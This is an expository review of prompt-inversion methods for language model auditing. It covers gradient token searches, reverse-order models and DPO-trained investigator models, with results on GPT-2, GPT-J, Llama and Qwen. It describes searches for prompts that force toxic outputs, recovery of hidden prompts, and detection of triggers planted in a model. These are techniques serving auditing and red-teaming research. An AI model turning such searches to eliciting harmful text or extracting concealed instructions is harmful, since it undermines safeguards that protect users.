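When the target output is fixed, as in most work on inversion, the autoregressive term makes no difference. The search changes only prompt tokens, and the model processes all of them before it generates any output, so the gradient accounts for every way they affect the objective. Any advantage ARCA has over AutoPrompt must then come from the averaging. When the search also chooses the output, the split is essential. Jones and colleagues searched for French or German prompts that lead to English text, and ARCA found some at every length they tried, while AutoPrompt found none.

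### The tests on GPT-2 and GPT-J

Jones and colleagues tested the methods on a version of GPT-2 with 762 million parameters and on GPT-J, an open model with six billion. Their first set of targets was short online comments that at least half of the annotators had considered toxic, with 68 targets of one token, 332 of two and 592 of three. For each target they ran ARCA, AutoPrompt and GBDA from five random starts, with prompts of two to eight tokens.

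ARCA did best in nearly every setting, and its lead was greatest on the longer targets. But every method failed on more than half of the three-token targets, and GBDA reached fewer than 1% of them on GPT-2. Among targets that at least one run of any method reached, the success rates on GPT-2 were 58% for ARCA, 29% for AutoPrompt and 4% for GBDA. These rates are useful for comparing the methods, but they overstate how often an auditor would succeed because they exclude every target that no method reached.

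The second set was the names of the 100 US senators in office in October 2022. The table gives success rates averaged over all prompt lengths.

| Method | GPT-2, any tokens | GPT-2, lower case only | GPT-J, any tokens | GPT-J, lower case only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCA | 72% | 55% | 58% | 41% |
| AutoPrompt | 58% | 30% | 50% | 26% |
| GBDA | at most 5% | at most 5% | at most 5% | at most 5% |

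Some of the prompts reflect correct facts, others reflect mistakes, and some contain what looks like filler. GPT-2 completes "Obama challenger" with "Mitt Romney", and "football Cincinnati coach" with "Tommy Tuberville", who coached the University of Cincinnati's team before he went into politics. But it also completes "Oklahoma Senator" with "John Cornyn", who represents Texas, and "wildfires Alaska Democrat" with "Lisa Murkowski", who is a Republican. "Wildfires" may be there only to reach the required number of tokens. "Signing" looks equally unnecessary in "signing retired astronaut", which leads to "Mark Kelly". An auditor would want to delete such words and run the prompt again before drawing any conclusion from them.

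When ARCA succeeded, it took an average of about 2 seconds for one-token targets, 9 seconds for two and 12 seconds for three. AutoPrompt was consistently slower, although each of its steps needs only one gradient, compared with 32 for ARCA. ARCA was probably faster because it reaches a working prompt in fewer steps and can stop sooner.

### Adding fluency to the objective

Nothing in log p(y|x) favours readable prompts, and Jones and colleagues describe many of the results as unnatural or gibberish. They made two additions to the objective. One is a perplexity term, adapted from the fluency score in GBDA. For a prompt of n tokens it is the average log-probability of each token given those before it:

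[log p(x₂|x₁) + log p(x₃|x₁, x₂) + … + log p(xₙ|x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)] / (n − 1)

The target model itself supplies these probabilities. The search maximises the log-likelihood of the target output plus this average multiplied by a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1.

This resembles Bayes' rule, but it gives the prior less influence because it averages the log-probabilities instead of summing them. With both weights at 1, the fluency of a five-token prompt counts a quarter as much as it would in the posterior. The formula also leaves out the probability of the first token, so an odd opening is penalized only through its effect on what follows.

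The other addition is a fixed opening phrase, such as "Did you hear that", and the search fills in the rest of the prompt. This guarantees that part of the prompt is normal English and lets an auditor ask about a particular person or situation. The results are still rough. One of the better ones is "call bullies cattle bc", which GPT-2 completes with "they are cowards".

The same idea works with GCG, but when Nando Tezoh and colleagues added the full log-prior to the quiz-question search, the likelihoods fell from well above those of the real questions to about the same level. The prompts were still much less fluent than real questions. In one case, the target was "Sebastian Vettel" and the search returned "how didevite coach game of mous instruments of change", which the model seems to have answered with "the sitar".

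One reason may be that fluent prompts are hard to reach from a random start. Once a few positions hold gibberish, a normal word in the next position doesn't make the text much more probable, so the fluency term gives the search little guidance. Starting from a question written by a reverse language model helped considerably. The resulting prompts overlapped substantially with real questions in fluency, although their likelihoods dropped below those of the real questions.

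Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) found in *Prompts have evil twins* that the search's starting point matters even when the prompt need not be readable. For each of 100 harmless instructions, they generated 100 responses with the model Vicuna and used GCG to find a prompt that made all of those responses likely. In 90% of cases, the search found a prompt closer in effect to the original when it started from GPT-4's guess at the instruction than when it started from arbitrary tokens. GPT-4's guesses alone did about as well as the search from arbitrary tokens.

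For the instruction "Describe the star formation process.", GPT-4 guessed "What leads to the creation of new stars?" The search turned this guess into "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect". Each prompt was scored by the average drop in a response's log-likelihood compared with the original instruction. The guess scored 16.3 and the garbled version 4.4, so a typical response was about 80 times less probable after the garbled prompt than after the original, and about 12 million times less probable after GPT-4's question. A fluency penalty made the match worse in 70% of cases. Restricting the search to common English tokens made little difference.

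### Later searches and their cost

GCG and PEZ have stayed in use. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), for instance, considers PEZ as an alternative to GCG in a search for text that produces chosen activity inside a model. Skapars and colleagues note that GCG did better than ARCA, PEZ and GBDA in a competition to find triggers the organisers had planted in a model.

Skapars and colleagues' own algorithm, SODA (sparse one-hot discrete Adam), goes back to blending tokens. Like GBDA, it keeps a weight for every token at every position and turns the weights into probabilities. After each step it shrinks all the weights, by 10% in the experiments on the smallest model, so that a token that gains a high weight early can't dominate for long. It clears the optimiser's record of past gradients every 50 steps and starts again from new random weights every 1,500 steps. At every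 step it also picks the token with the highest weight in each position and tests whether the resulting prompt is a solution.

They compared the methods on recovering prompts of one to ten random tokens from that model, which has 33 million parameters. All the methods had the same objective and similar computing time. When the methods could use the model's scores for every possible next token after the hidden prompt, SODA recovered 79.5% of the prompts exactly, PEZ 14.1%, GCG 11.8% and ARCA 10.1%. When SODA did not shrink the weights, its rate fell to 20%. When the methods had only 25 tokens of output text, SODA recovered 3.6% of the prompts, GCG 1.7%, ARCA 1.6% and PEZ 0.9%.

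The large gap in the first test is weak evidence about auditing. An auditor usually has a target text but no hidden prompt whose scores the search could match, so the second test is closer to auditing. Even that test counts only exact recoveries, so it doesn't measure whether SODA is also better at finding any prompt that produces the target, though it may well be.

Searches have also come to use more compute. With an eight-token prompt and 32 candidates per position, 50 rounds of ARCA test at most 12,800 candidates. In the comparison by Skapars and colleagues, ARCA and GCG each used about 490,700 forward passes per prompt. SODA took about 12 seconds for 1,000 steps on the smallest model and 30 seconds on the smallest GPT-2. On the largest model they tried, a Qwen 2.5 model with three billion parameters, a full search of 100,000 steps took up to 25 minutes per prompt. The computation in a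 forward pass is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the same search on a model with 70 billion parameters would need more than twenty times as much.

These searches also require the prompt length to be set in advance. An auditor doesn't know which length will work and has to repeat the search for several, which multiplies the computation. An auditor without the model's weights can't compute gradients, but can search on an open model and test whether the prompt transfers. Some of the prompts that Jones and colleagues found for GPT-2 also worked on GPT-3. The other option is to use methods that need no gradient, such as genetic search and trained inverse models.

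## Models trained to predict text in reverse order

A token-swapping search starts over for every target output, and most of the prompts it finds are hard to read. A reverse language model could avoid both problems. It predicts each token from the tokens that follow, so it can write a prompt for "over the lazy dog" from right to left. Once trained, it can propose prompts for any target.

### The same probability from either end

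The probability of a text splits into one factor per token, and the split can start from either end:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂|x₁) × … × p(xₙ|x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(xₙ) × p(xₙ₋₁|xₙ) × … × p(x₁|x₂, …, xₙ)

Both lines follow from the definition of conditional probability, by which p(a, b) equals p(a) × p(b|a) and also p(b) × p(a|b).

*Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler, 2024) gives a small example in which a text has the same probability read forwards or backwards. The example uses the 81 multiplications of two digits from 1 to 9, written with two-digit answers and assumed to be equally common. Reading "3 × 4 = 12" forwards, the 3 has a probability of 1/9, the 4 has a probability of 1/9, and the answer is then certain, so the total probability is 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81. Reading backwards, the final 2 has a probability of 12/81, because 12 of the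 answers end in 2. Four of those 12 answers have a 1 before the 2, and one of those four has 4 as its second factor, after which the 3 is certain. The total probability is 12/81 × 4/12 × 1/4, which is also 1/81.

The backward reading is already a small inversion. Given the target "12", a perfect reverse model would propose 2 × 6, 3 × 4, 4 × 3 and 6 × 2 equally often, and each of them is a correct prompt. The same holds for any prompt x of n tokens and any target y:

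p(x|y) = p(xₙ|y) × p(xₙ₋₁|xₙ, y) × … × p(x₁|x₂, …, xₙ, y)

This is the posterior over prompts given the output. Unlike a forward model, a reverse model can generate prompts from it token by token, because each factor is a prediction of one token from the tokens that follow it, and a network can learn this prediction from examples.

### Training on reversed tokens

A program tokenises the text in its normal direction, reverses the list of tokens and trains an ordinary transformer on the result. Tokenising before reversing keeps the same tokens as in the original text, as Suhail and colleagues point out. Reversing the letters first would turn "lazy dog" into "god yzal", which contains a different English word and a string that a tokeniser would have to break into fragments.

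Nothing else about the model has to change. The sample code for a reverse version of Pythia-160m on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, loads the model with the same standard software as the forward version. The code tokenises "but I told him, the cheese was the best", reverses the order of the tokens, lets the model continue the sequence and then puts the result back in normal order.

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) train one model on text in both directions, keeping chosen strings, such as names, in their normal order within the reversed text. They wanted to fix a weakness of forward models, which can learn that A has a feature B and still fail to name A when given B. This weakness is also a reason to train a reverse model for inversion instead of asking an ordinary model what might have come before a text.

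Training can also start from a finished forward model. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Modeling in Large Language Models*, continued training Llama 2 7B on reversed text. Its loss, which measures how badly a model predicts each token, started high and fell within a few steps, but stayed above the same model's loss on normal text. Such a model may be good enough for narrow uses. Nando Tezoh and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on reversed quiz questions and answers, and used it to supply starting points for sampling.

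### Is reverse prediction harder?

A forward model and a reverse model that had both learned the true probabilities would have the same average loss, because the probabilities they assign to a text's tokens multiply to the same total. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) concludes that the usual training objective favors neither direction. One direction might still be easier for real models to learn. In 1951, Claude Shannon had people guess the next or the previous letter of a text. According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, he noted that guessing backwards seemed much harder but led to only slightly worse scores.

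When Yu and colleagues trained the Llama 2 7B architecture from scratch, the loss curves for normal and reversed text were almost identical in every language they tried. The two losses differed on individual texts, and the reverse loss was lower for more than half of them. For example, an article about ladybirds in the garden was easier to predict backwards, while a repetitive page from a software manual was easier forwards. Yu and colleagues suspect that coherent writing favours the reverse direction, but they support this with examples rather than a measure of coherence.

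Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for smaller differences. They trained pairs of models on about 27 billion tokens of web text. The models in each pair differed only in the direction in which they predicted text. The table shows how much higher the reverse model's final loss was.

| Parameters | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 million | −0.33% | +0.15% |
| 13.7 million | +0.10% | +0.63% |
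| 22.0 million | +0.11% | +1.49% |
| 55.6 million | +0.26% | +1.64% |
| 162 million | +0.49% | +2.07% |
| 405 million | +0.76% | +2.65% |

The gap also grew as the models received longer stretches of text, and it appeared in all the other languages tested, including Finnish, Turkish and Vietnamese. The tokeniser could have caused the gap, because it learns its word pieces from text in the normal direction. To test this, Papadopoulos and colleagues reversed the letters in their Greek and French data and trained a new tokeniser on the result. The gap stayed the same, and the models that predicted the text in its original order still did better.

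Reverse prediction seems to be harder, but only slightly. For the largest English pair, the forward model's loss was 2.880 and the reverse model's was 2.902, which correspond to the uncertainty of choosing among about 17.8 and 18.2 equally likely tokens. A difference that small would be hard to see in the curves that Yu and colleagues compared, so the two studies do not really conflict. Each reverse model in the table also has a lower loss than the next smaller forward model, so an auditor could make up for the difference by using a somewhat larger reverse model.

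Papadopoulos and colleagues' explanation is that some computations are easy to do and hard to undo. They trained a pair of models on lines containing two prime numbers below 100,000, smaller one first, followed by their product. The forward model learned to multiply, though imperfectly. The reverse model was given the product first and had to predict the larger prime next, but it extracted less than one bit of information about that prime. Given both the product and the larger prime, it predicted the smaller one almost perfectly, since that takes only a division. Ordinary prose is very different from arithmetic, but this limit matters for inversion when the target output is the result of a long calculation. A reverse model may then write a prompt of the right kind with the wrong numbers.

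Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LEDOM*, also found a higher final loss for reverse models, at two and seven billion parameters. They attribute it partly to language itself, saying that a token is on average less predictable from what follows it than from what precedes it. That can't hold for the true probabilities, because the two products are equal for every text, so the average uncertainty per token must be equal too. The difference has to lie in what a network of limited size can learn, as with the primes.

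### From a target to a prompt

To find a prompt for "over the lazy dog" with a reverse model, an auditor would go through these steps:

1. Tokenise the target and reverse it, which gives "dog", "lazy", "the", "over".
2. Let the reverse model continue. It might draw "jumps" first, then "fox", "brown", "quick" and "The".
3. Stop at a chosen length, or when the model produces its marker for the beginning of a text, and put the tokens back in normal order.
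4. Repeat this to collect, say, a hundred different prompts.
5. Run the target model on each prompt followed by the target, compute p(y|x), and keep the prompts with the highest values.

The target model runs once per candidate prompt, so a hundred candidates take a hundred forward passes, whereas GCG and ARCA can use hundreds of thousands. The method doesn't require access to the target model's weights or a prompt length fixed in advance.

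The last step is essential because samples from a posterior favour common prompts over effective ones. Suppose that "I have always wanted to visit" is a hundred times as common as "The capital of France is", and that "Paris" follows the first in 3% of cases and the second in 90%. The first would then precede "Paris" 300 times for every 90 times the second does, so a perfect reverse model would propose it more than three times as often, although the target model is unlikely to continue it with "Paris". Rescoring with the target model corrects the order, provided that the better prompt is among the samples.

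However, rescoring can't add prompts that the reverse model fails to propose. A reverse model learns which texts come before y in its training data, while an auditor wants to know which prompts make one particular model write y. For well-known facts and stock phrases, these are largely the same, since the target model learned from similar text. They differ where the target model has made a mistake of its own, which is often what an auditor is looking for. GPT-2 completes "Oklahoma Senator" with "John Cornyn", but few writers have ever put those phrases together, so a reverse model trained on web text would hardly ever propose that prompt.

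Chat models create another mismatch for a reverse model trained only on web pages. After further training on conversations, chat models give many answers in a style that was rare on the web, and the reverse model's training data contains few of the questions that lead to such answers.

### The first use in an audit

Pfau, Infanger and colleagues were the first to use a reverse model for auditing, in 2023. Their reverse model had 160 million parameters, the same size as Pythia-160m, the forward model they audited. They used the reverse model to guide a beam search, which keeps a fixed number of promising partial prompts and, at each step, lengthens them by a token and drops the weakest. They searched for prompts that would lead Pythia to write particular toxic statements, and measured success by the probability that it would write them.

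On this measure, Pfau and colleagues got better results with the reverse model than with GCG. That is surprising, since GCG uses gradients to raise the likelihood of the target directly, while the reverse model works without gradients or, as they stress, any access to the target model's weights. But the result comes from one very small model, and the success of a gradient search depends heavily on where it starts and how long it runs. With enough steps, a gradient search can probably beat any prompt in ordinary language, as GCG beat the real questions in the later quiz experiment, though the prompts it finds are harder to read.

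The reverse model's prompts were also more likely than GCG's to work on Llama 2. This fits with the reverse model's reliance on patterns in ordinary text, which every large model has learned. GCG instead exploits whatever raises the probability of the output in the one model it is searching, including that model's quirks. For an auditor, a prompt that works on many models is more likely to reflect something general about language but less likely to reveal what is peculiar to the target.

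### Larger reverse models

LEDOM, by Yin and colleagues, is the largest purely reverse model of the group. They trained versions with two and seven billion parameters on 435 billion tokens, about two thirds general text and the rest mathematics and code. For each version, they also trained a forward model with the same architecture, tokeniser and data. Each seven-billion-parameter model took about 628 hours on 64 graphics processors, or about 40,000 processor-hours. Few auditors could pay for that much computing, but Yin and colleagues have released the models.

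Many of the sample outputs are convincing. Given the sentence "That is why Mike gave up his job and started his own business", LEDOM wrote a story about a boy from a poor family who paid his own way through college and took a bank job he didn't want to keep. Given a worked solution that ends with 3 × 7 = 21 eggs in a week, it wrote a question about a cat that eats three eggs a day. It put an account of Robert Oppenheimer at the first atomic bomb test before "Now I become death, the destroyer of worlds".

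These are selected examples, and they show what plausibly comes before a text. Yin and colleagues did not measure how often a forward model would continue Mike's story with the sentence about his business. A forward model seems unlikely to do so often, because the story could continue in many ways.

On standard benchmarks, the larger LEDOM did worse than its forward counterpart. It correctly answered 39% of the trivia questions in TriviaQA, compared with 57% for the forward model, and solved 1.7% of school mathematics problems, compared with 16.8%. But a reverse model can only answer a question that comes after its answer in the text, so the test texts put the answer first, an order that is rare in real documents. The benchmarks also tested whether LEDOM could produce the answer to a given question, while inversion requires producing the question from the answer, so the scores are weak evidence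 of how well it would do at inversion.

Better evidence comes from using reverse models to check answers. Varun, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs*, introduced time-reversed language models, which generate or score a query when given a response. They pretrained and fine-tuned one version in reverse token order. A forward model wrote several responses to a query, and the reverse model picked the one from which the query was easiest to predict. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, this did up to 5% better than letting the forward model choose by its own probabilities.

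Yin and colleagues applied the same idea to mathematics. They fine-tuned LEDOM on mathematical text, sampled 64 solutions to each problem, and chose among them by combining LEDOM's score with the forward model's. For a mathematical version of Qwen, this method solved 23.3% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, compared with 16.7% for greedy decoding and 11.3% for a random choice among the 64. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the gain over greedy decoding was two problems. On a larger test of 500 problems, the gain was smaller, from 78.0% to 80.8%.

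In one of the paper's examples, the solution that the forward model ranked highest ignored the fact that a download must restart from the beginning. LEDOM gave this solution a low score because the restart mentioned in the problem was hard to predict from a solution that ignored it. So a reverse model's probabilities can depend on a prompt's details as well as its general topic, which is necessary for inversion. However, scoring an existing prompt is easier than writing one.

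### Learning from the target model's own text

Suhail and colleagues' method, previous-token prediction (PTP), deals with the mismatch between the training data and the target model by training the reverse model from scratch on text that the target model generated. They use no web text at this stage and don't need the target model's weights or probabilities.

The target model receives each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in the vocabulary on its own and continues it to a length of 256 tokens. A new network with the architecture of Qwen3-0.6B but random initial weights is then trained on the reversed texts. One round produces about 38 million tokens and takes about an hour on one GPU. The next round starts from the same tokens but samples new continuations, which worked better than reusing a fixed set.

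In theory, text written by the target model is the right training data. When the target model writes x followed by y, the probability of y is p(y|x), the likelihood that an auditor cares about. A perfect reverse model of such text would sample prompts from the posterior for this particular target model, which reflects the model's mistakes. The prior would be the distribution of text that the target model writes from a random first token.

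The actual procedure differs from this in ways that matter for audits. The target model samples only from its five most probable tokens at each step, so the data contain nothing that is unlikely under the model. A rare target output will probably never appear among the 150,000 texts in a round, so the reverse model has to generalise from other text. The texts are also plain continuations rather than answers to users, so Suhail and colleagues fine-tune the reverse model on 400 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, paired with the target model's responses.

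They tested it on 100 further ShareGPT prompts. For each, the reverse model received a single response and had to write the prompt.

| Target model | Reported exact match | Token F1 | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, chat version | 64.8% | 63.6% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, base version | 35.1% | 33.1% | 74.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, chat version | 17% | 12% | 84% |

Cosine similarity compares numerical summaries of what two texts mean. Token F1 measures how many tokens the reconstruction and the original share, penalising both missing and extra tokens. The figures for Llama 2 are low partly because the reverse model used Qwen's tokeniser, which differs from Llama 2's.

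The exact-match and token F1 scores in the first two columns are inconsistent. Suhail and colleagues define an exact match as a reconstruction with the same tokens as the original. Every exact match therefore also scores 100% on token F1, and no other reconstruction can score below zero, so the average token F1 can't be lower than the exact-match rate. Yet it is lower in all three rows. The unrounded exact-match rate in the first row is 64.77%, although 100 all-or-nothing results should give a whole-number percentage. The paper also describes many of the exact-match scores as close to 1, although each should be either 0 or 1.

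The column most likely contains a graded score, perhaps the share of positions at which the two prompts have the same token. If so, 64.8% is not the proportion of prompts that PTP recovered exactly, though the true proportion may not be far below it. The paper gives an uncertainty of 4.54 points. If that is the standard error over 100 prompts, nearly all the individual scores must be close to 0 or 1, so PTP would have got most prompts either almost entirely right or almost entirely wrong.

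For comparison, Suhail and colleagues trained output2prompt, an earlier inverse model that also works from text alone, on responses from the same Qwen model. Its best version reached 25.4% on the doubtful exact-match score. It scored slightly higher than PTP on cosine similarity (89.4%) and on two other measures that credit partial or approximate matches. PTP's advantage is thus in recovering the precise wording.

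An auditor cares more about whether the reconstructed prompt reproduces the response. Suhail and colleagues ran the reconstructed prompts through Qwen and compared the new responses with the original ones. The exact-match score was 61.8%, slightly below the score for the prompts themselves. This suggests that PTP's prompts seldom reproduced the response unless they matched the original prompt.

The cosine similarity of the responses was 88.1%, but two texts can score highly on that by sharing a topic. A rival method, which has a language model guess a prompt and refine it, scored 88.8%, even though its responses had a token F1 of only 1.5% with the originals. One of PTP's examples shows how much responses can differ despite a high score. Asked how to find out competitors' pricing strategies, GPT-4o had suggested market research and posing as a customer. From this answer, the reverse model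 trained on Qwen reconstructed a request for current and future trends in pricing and for ways to gain market share. GPT-4o replied with a list of pricing methods. Suhail and colleagues count this as a successful transfer between models, but the reconstructed prompt would not give an auditor the original answer.

The most worrying result concerns the fine-tuning, which Suhail and colleagues describe as a light adjustment of format. They argue that the reverse model learns the inversion itself from the target model's text, and they do show that the 400 fine-tuning prompts are far too few on their own. But when they replaced those with 30,000 prompts from a different collection and tested on the same ShareGPT prompts, BLEU, a measure of shared phrases, fell from 63 to 26 for the prompts and from 65 to 13 for the responses. If fine-tuning only adjusts the format, it is odd that 75 times as much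 data does so much worse. Perhaps ShareGPT prompts have a style that 400 examples are enough to teach. Or some test prompts may closely resemble prompts in the fine-tuning set, which can easily happen in a collection of real conversations. Searching for near-duplicates between the two sets would help settle this.

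## Training an inverse model against the target model

When a reverse-order model is trained on ordinary text, the target model is used only to rank the prompts it generates. Li and colleagues also use the target model during training. They train their *investigator models* first on text that the target model wrote, and then on how likely the investigators' prompts make the target output.

An investigator is an ordinary language model that reads and writes from left to right. It can produce a prompt x for a target output y because y can come first in its input. Training can therefore start from an already trained language model and keep what that model has learned about language. One drawback is that the investigator must write the start of the prompt before the ending that leads into y. A reverse-order model starts with the token next to y, where the transition from prompt to output matters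 most.

### The objective

Let q(x|y) be the probability that the investigator writes prompt x for target y. Li and colleagues want to maximise the average, over many targets and over the prompts written for them, of

log p(y|x) − β₁ log q(x|y) + β₂ log p(x)

The first term is the reward, the log-likelihood of the target output. The average of −log q(x|y) is the entropy of the investigator's prompts, which is high when the investigator spreads probability over many prompts and zero when it always generates the same one. The last term favours fluent prompts, using the probability the target model assigns to the prompt as ordinary text. Without the last two terms, the ideal investigator would generate only the most effective prompt for each target, even if it wasn't fluent.

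If both weights were 1, the ideal investigator would sample from the posterior. Li and colleagues set β₁ to 0.6 and β₂ to 0.1 in their test on web text, which gives the likelihood more influence than it has under Bayes' rule.

### Learning from swapped pairs

It is easy to get an output from a prompt, so the training data come from running the target model forwards:

1. Take a prompt x from a large collection of text.
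2. Let the target model continue it with greedy decoding, which gives an output y.
3. Store the pair with y as the input and x as the answer.
4. After collecting many pairs, train the investigator to predict each x from its y.

This is supervised training, the same kind used to train translation models on examples. In the published version of their paper, Li and colleagues call it fitting a reverse model, although the model still generates text from left to right.

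In this stage, the investigator mostly learns to match the subject of the output. Given a text on teaching strategies, for example, it tends to write a prompt about education. This happens because even a million pairs cover a tiny part of the possible outputs. An investigator that learned the exact distribution of pairs would need no further training. It would write only prompts that work, since every y in the data was produced from its x by greedy decoding.

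One test target begins partway through a description of the red panda, with "Long and 3-6 kg in weight", and goes on to cover the animal's range, its family, *Ailuridae*, and its distant relation to the giant panda. After supervised training, the investigator wrote a passage about the red panda's popularity at a zoo, ending with the statement that it is a mammal. The passage is about the right animal, but nothing in it leads to the target's first word, "Long".

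### Learning from comparisons

The next stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues developed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) to train chatbots on human judgements. People compare two answers to a question, and the chatbot learns to make the preferred one more probable. Li and colleagues replace the people with the target model. For each target output, the investigator writes several prompts. A program pairs them up and marks as preferred the prompt that gives the higher p(y|x) under the target model. This stage needs target outputs but no gold prompts.

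Training then adjusts the investigator to maximise, for each pair of a preferred prompt x⁺ and a rejected prompt x⁻,

log σ( β [ log q(x⁺|y)/q₀(x⁺|y) − log q(x⁻|y)/q₀(x⁻|y) ] )

Here q₀ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the investigator from before this stage, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The bracket measures how much training has raised the probability of the preferred prompt relative to the rejected one. At the start, q and q₀ are identical, so the bracket is 0 and σ is 0.5. If β is 1, training must multiply the ratio of the two probabilities by 9 to bring σ up to 0.9. If β is 0.1, the factor is 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. With a small β, training therefore moves the investigator much further from the reference model.

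DPO needs no gradients from the target model, whose only job is to score finished prompts.

### Why the investigator started copying

Preference training raised the scores, but it also taught the investigator to copy the target into its prompts. For the target "most inexhaustible source of magic", some runs mainly produced prompts such as "repeat after me, most inexhaustible source of magic". For the red panda target, the investigator wrote an encyclopaedia entry that contained nearly the whole target, almost word for word, which a filter for the word "repeat" would miss.

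Li and colleagues attribute this to transformers' tendency to repeat recent input. It probably also matters that one investigator has to produce prompts for thousands of target texts. A good natural prompt for one text is useless for the next, while copying works for nearly all of them, so almost every comparison pushes the investigator toward copying.

The mathematics of DPO makes the effect stronger. Rafailov and colleagues build on a known result about maximising a reward while staying close to a reference model, with β as the weight on closeness. With log p(y|x) as the reward, the best investigator satisfies

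q(x|y) ∝ q₀(x|y) × p(y|x)^(1/β)

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write the "repeat after me" prompt and "Famous quote from JK. Rowling: Words are our", a prompt that Li and colleagues found for the same target, and that the target has invented probabilities of 0.9 after the first and 0.6 after the second. The trained investigator would write the first prompt 1.5 times as often as the second with β at 1, and 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as often with β at 0.1. The paper's equations imply a β of 0.1 for the web-text test, but its pseudocode passes 0.5 at that step, which would make the ratio 2.25.

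The way the program labels the pairs probably adds to the collapse. Rafailov and colleagues' derivation assumes that preferences are uncertain when two rewards are close. In the example, the copying prompt should win only 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%, of the comparisons. In Li and colleagues' procedure it wins every time, just as it would against a prompt with a likelihood of one in a million, so DPO learns which prompt is better but not by how much.

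*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) later also traced the loss of variety to the objective. It shows that with weak regularisation, even the optimal solution to the usual objectives tends to be concentrated on a narrow range of outputs. When it is, better optimisation can't restore the variety.

### Penalising what earlier rounds found

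Li and colleagues' remedy is to train several investigators in turn and make each one avoid the prompts that its predecessors favour. They call the method FW, after the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a general optimisation method from 1956. It works as follows:

1. Train an investigator with DPO, as above. This is round 1.
2. Go back to the investigator from supervised training and run DPO again, now with the reward log p(y|x) − λ log q̄(x|y), where q̄ is the average of the investigators from all earlier rounds.
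3. Add the new investigator to the average, with equal weight for each round.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. To get a prompt from the combined model, pick one of the rounds at random and let its investigator write.

In the example, round 1 with a β of 0.1 gives the copying prompt a probability of 98.3% and the Rowling prompt 1.7%. With λ at 0.5, the copying prompt's reward in round 2 is log 0.9 − 0.5 × log 0.983, or about −0.10. The Rowling prompt's reward is log 0.6 − 0.5 × log 0.017, or about 1.53. Because this is much higher, the inverse model from round 2 writes the Rowling prompt almost every time, and averaging the two rounds gives both prompts nearly equal probabilities.

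The penalty follows from the entropy term in the objective. The Frank-Wolfe algorithm replaces a curved function with a linear approximation at the current point, finds the best solution to that simpler problem and moves part of the way towards it. The slope of the entropy with respect to the probability of a prompt is −log q̄(x|y) − 1, so giving a little more probability to a rare prompt raises the entropy more than giving it to a common one. The −1 is the same for every prompt and can be ignored. DPO already rewards entropy with a weight of β₂, because it keeps the model close to the reference model, so the penalty supplies only the remaining weight, λ = β₁ − β₂, which is 0.5 in the web-text test.

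The procedure only approximately matches the objective. The objective's fluency term compares a prompt with ordinary text, as scored by the target model. In the procedure, DPO instead keeps each new investigator close to the supervised one, which has already learned to write prompts related to y.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar idea, dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's probability. Subtracting λ log q̄ from the log-likelihood is equivalent to dividing the likelihood by q̄^λ.

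For the red panda, round 2 produced a sort of fact sheet with common names, size and weight, and round 3 produced the start of a news report about a genetic study. The fact sheet ends in "Red panda (2-3 ft." and the news report in "wolf fox (2.5 ft.", and "Long and 3-6 kg" could follow either. The copied entry from round 1 contains nearly all of the target but ends with a complete sentence about the bear family. So the later prompts lead into the target better, as a natural prompt should, but their content is unreliable. The fact sheet lists "Congo Red Panda" as a common name, and the news report calls the animal the world's first endangered species.

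However, the penalty applies to a prompt's wording, not its strategy. An unusually worded request to repeat the target has a low probability under the earlier investigators, so it largely avoids the penalty. This happened in a second test with targets unlike ordinary web text, where the sample prompts from all four rounds asked for the target verbatim in increasingly strange phrasing.

### The test with known answers

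To measure the effect of each stage, Li and colleagues used 64-token passages from FineWeb, a public collection of web text, as gold prompts. The target model was the version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B (2024) without chat training. The test targets were its greedy continuations of 4,096 passages.

The investigators started from the same Llama model. Supervised training used 1,000,000 pairs, and the DPO rounds used 25,000 target outputs with five prompts for each. In the table, the average score is the mean of log p(y|x) over the prompts an investigator generated. For the best score, Li and colleagues kept only the most effective prompt for each target, normally out of 25.

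| Stage | Average score | Best score | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| Round 1 (DPO alone) | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Round 2 | −1.406 | −1.067 | 2.578 |
| Round 3 | −1.255 | −0.885 | 1.662 |
| Round 4 | −1.015 | −0.599 | 1.088 |
| All four rounds combined | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

Li and colleagues give no unit for these scores, but they are almost certainly averages per token, in natural logarithms. If they were for whole targets, a typical prompt from the supervised investigator would give the entire text a probability of about 29%. That can't be right when the prompt only matches the target's subject and the target is as long as the red panda passage, which has nearly 50 words. As per-token averages, the scores mean that the best prompts gave each target token a typical probability of 43% after supervised training, 54% after DPO and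 59% with all four rounds.

The entropies also make sense as per-token values. They correspond to a choice among about 2.5 equally likely tokens at each position after supervised training, 1.5 after DPO and 13 in round 2. If they were totals for whole prompts, the supervised investigator would have only two or three prompts to choose from for each target.

DPO improved the scores but more than halved the entropy. Round 2, which had to avoid copying, did worse than plain supervised training on both scores, and so did round 3. By round 4 the best score was slightly above that of DPO alone, with more than twice the entropy. The paper gives no example from round 4 for this test, so it is unclear how far that round had gone back to copying.

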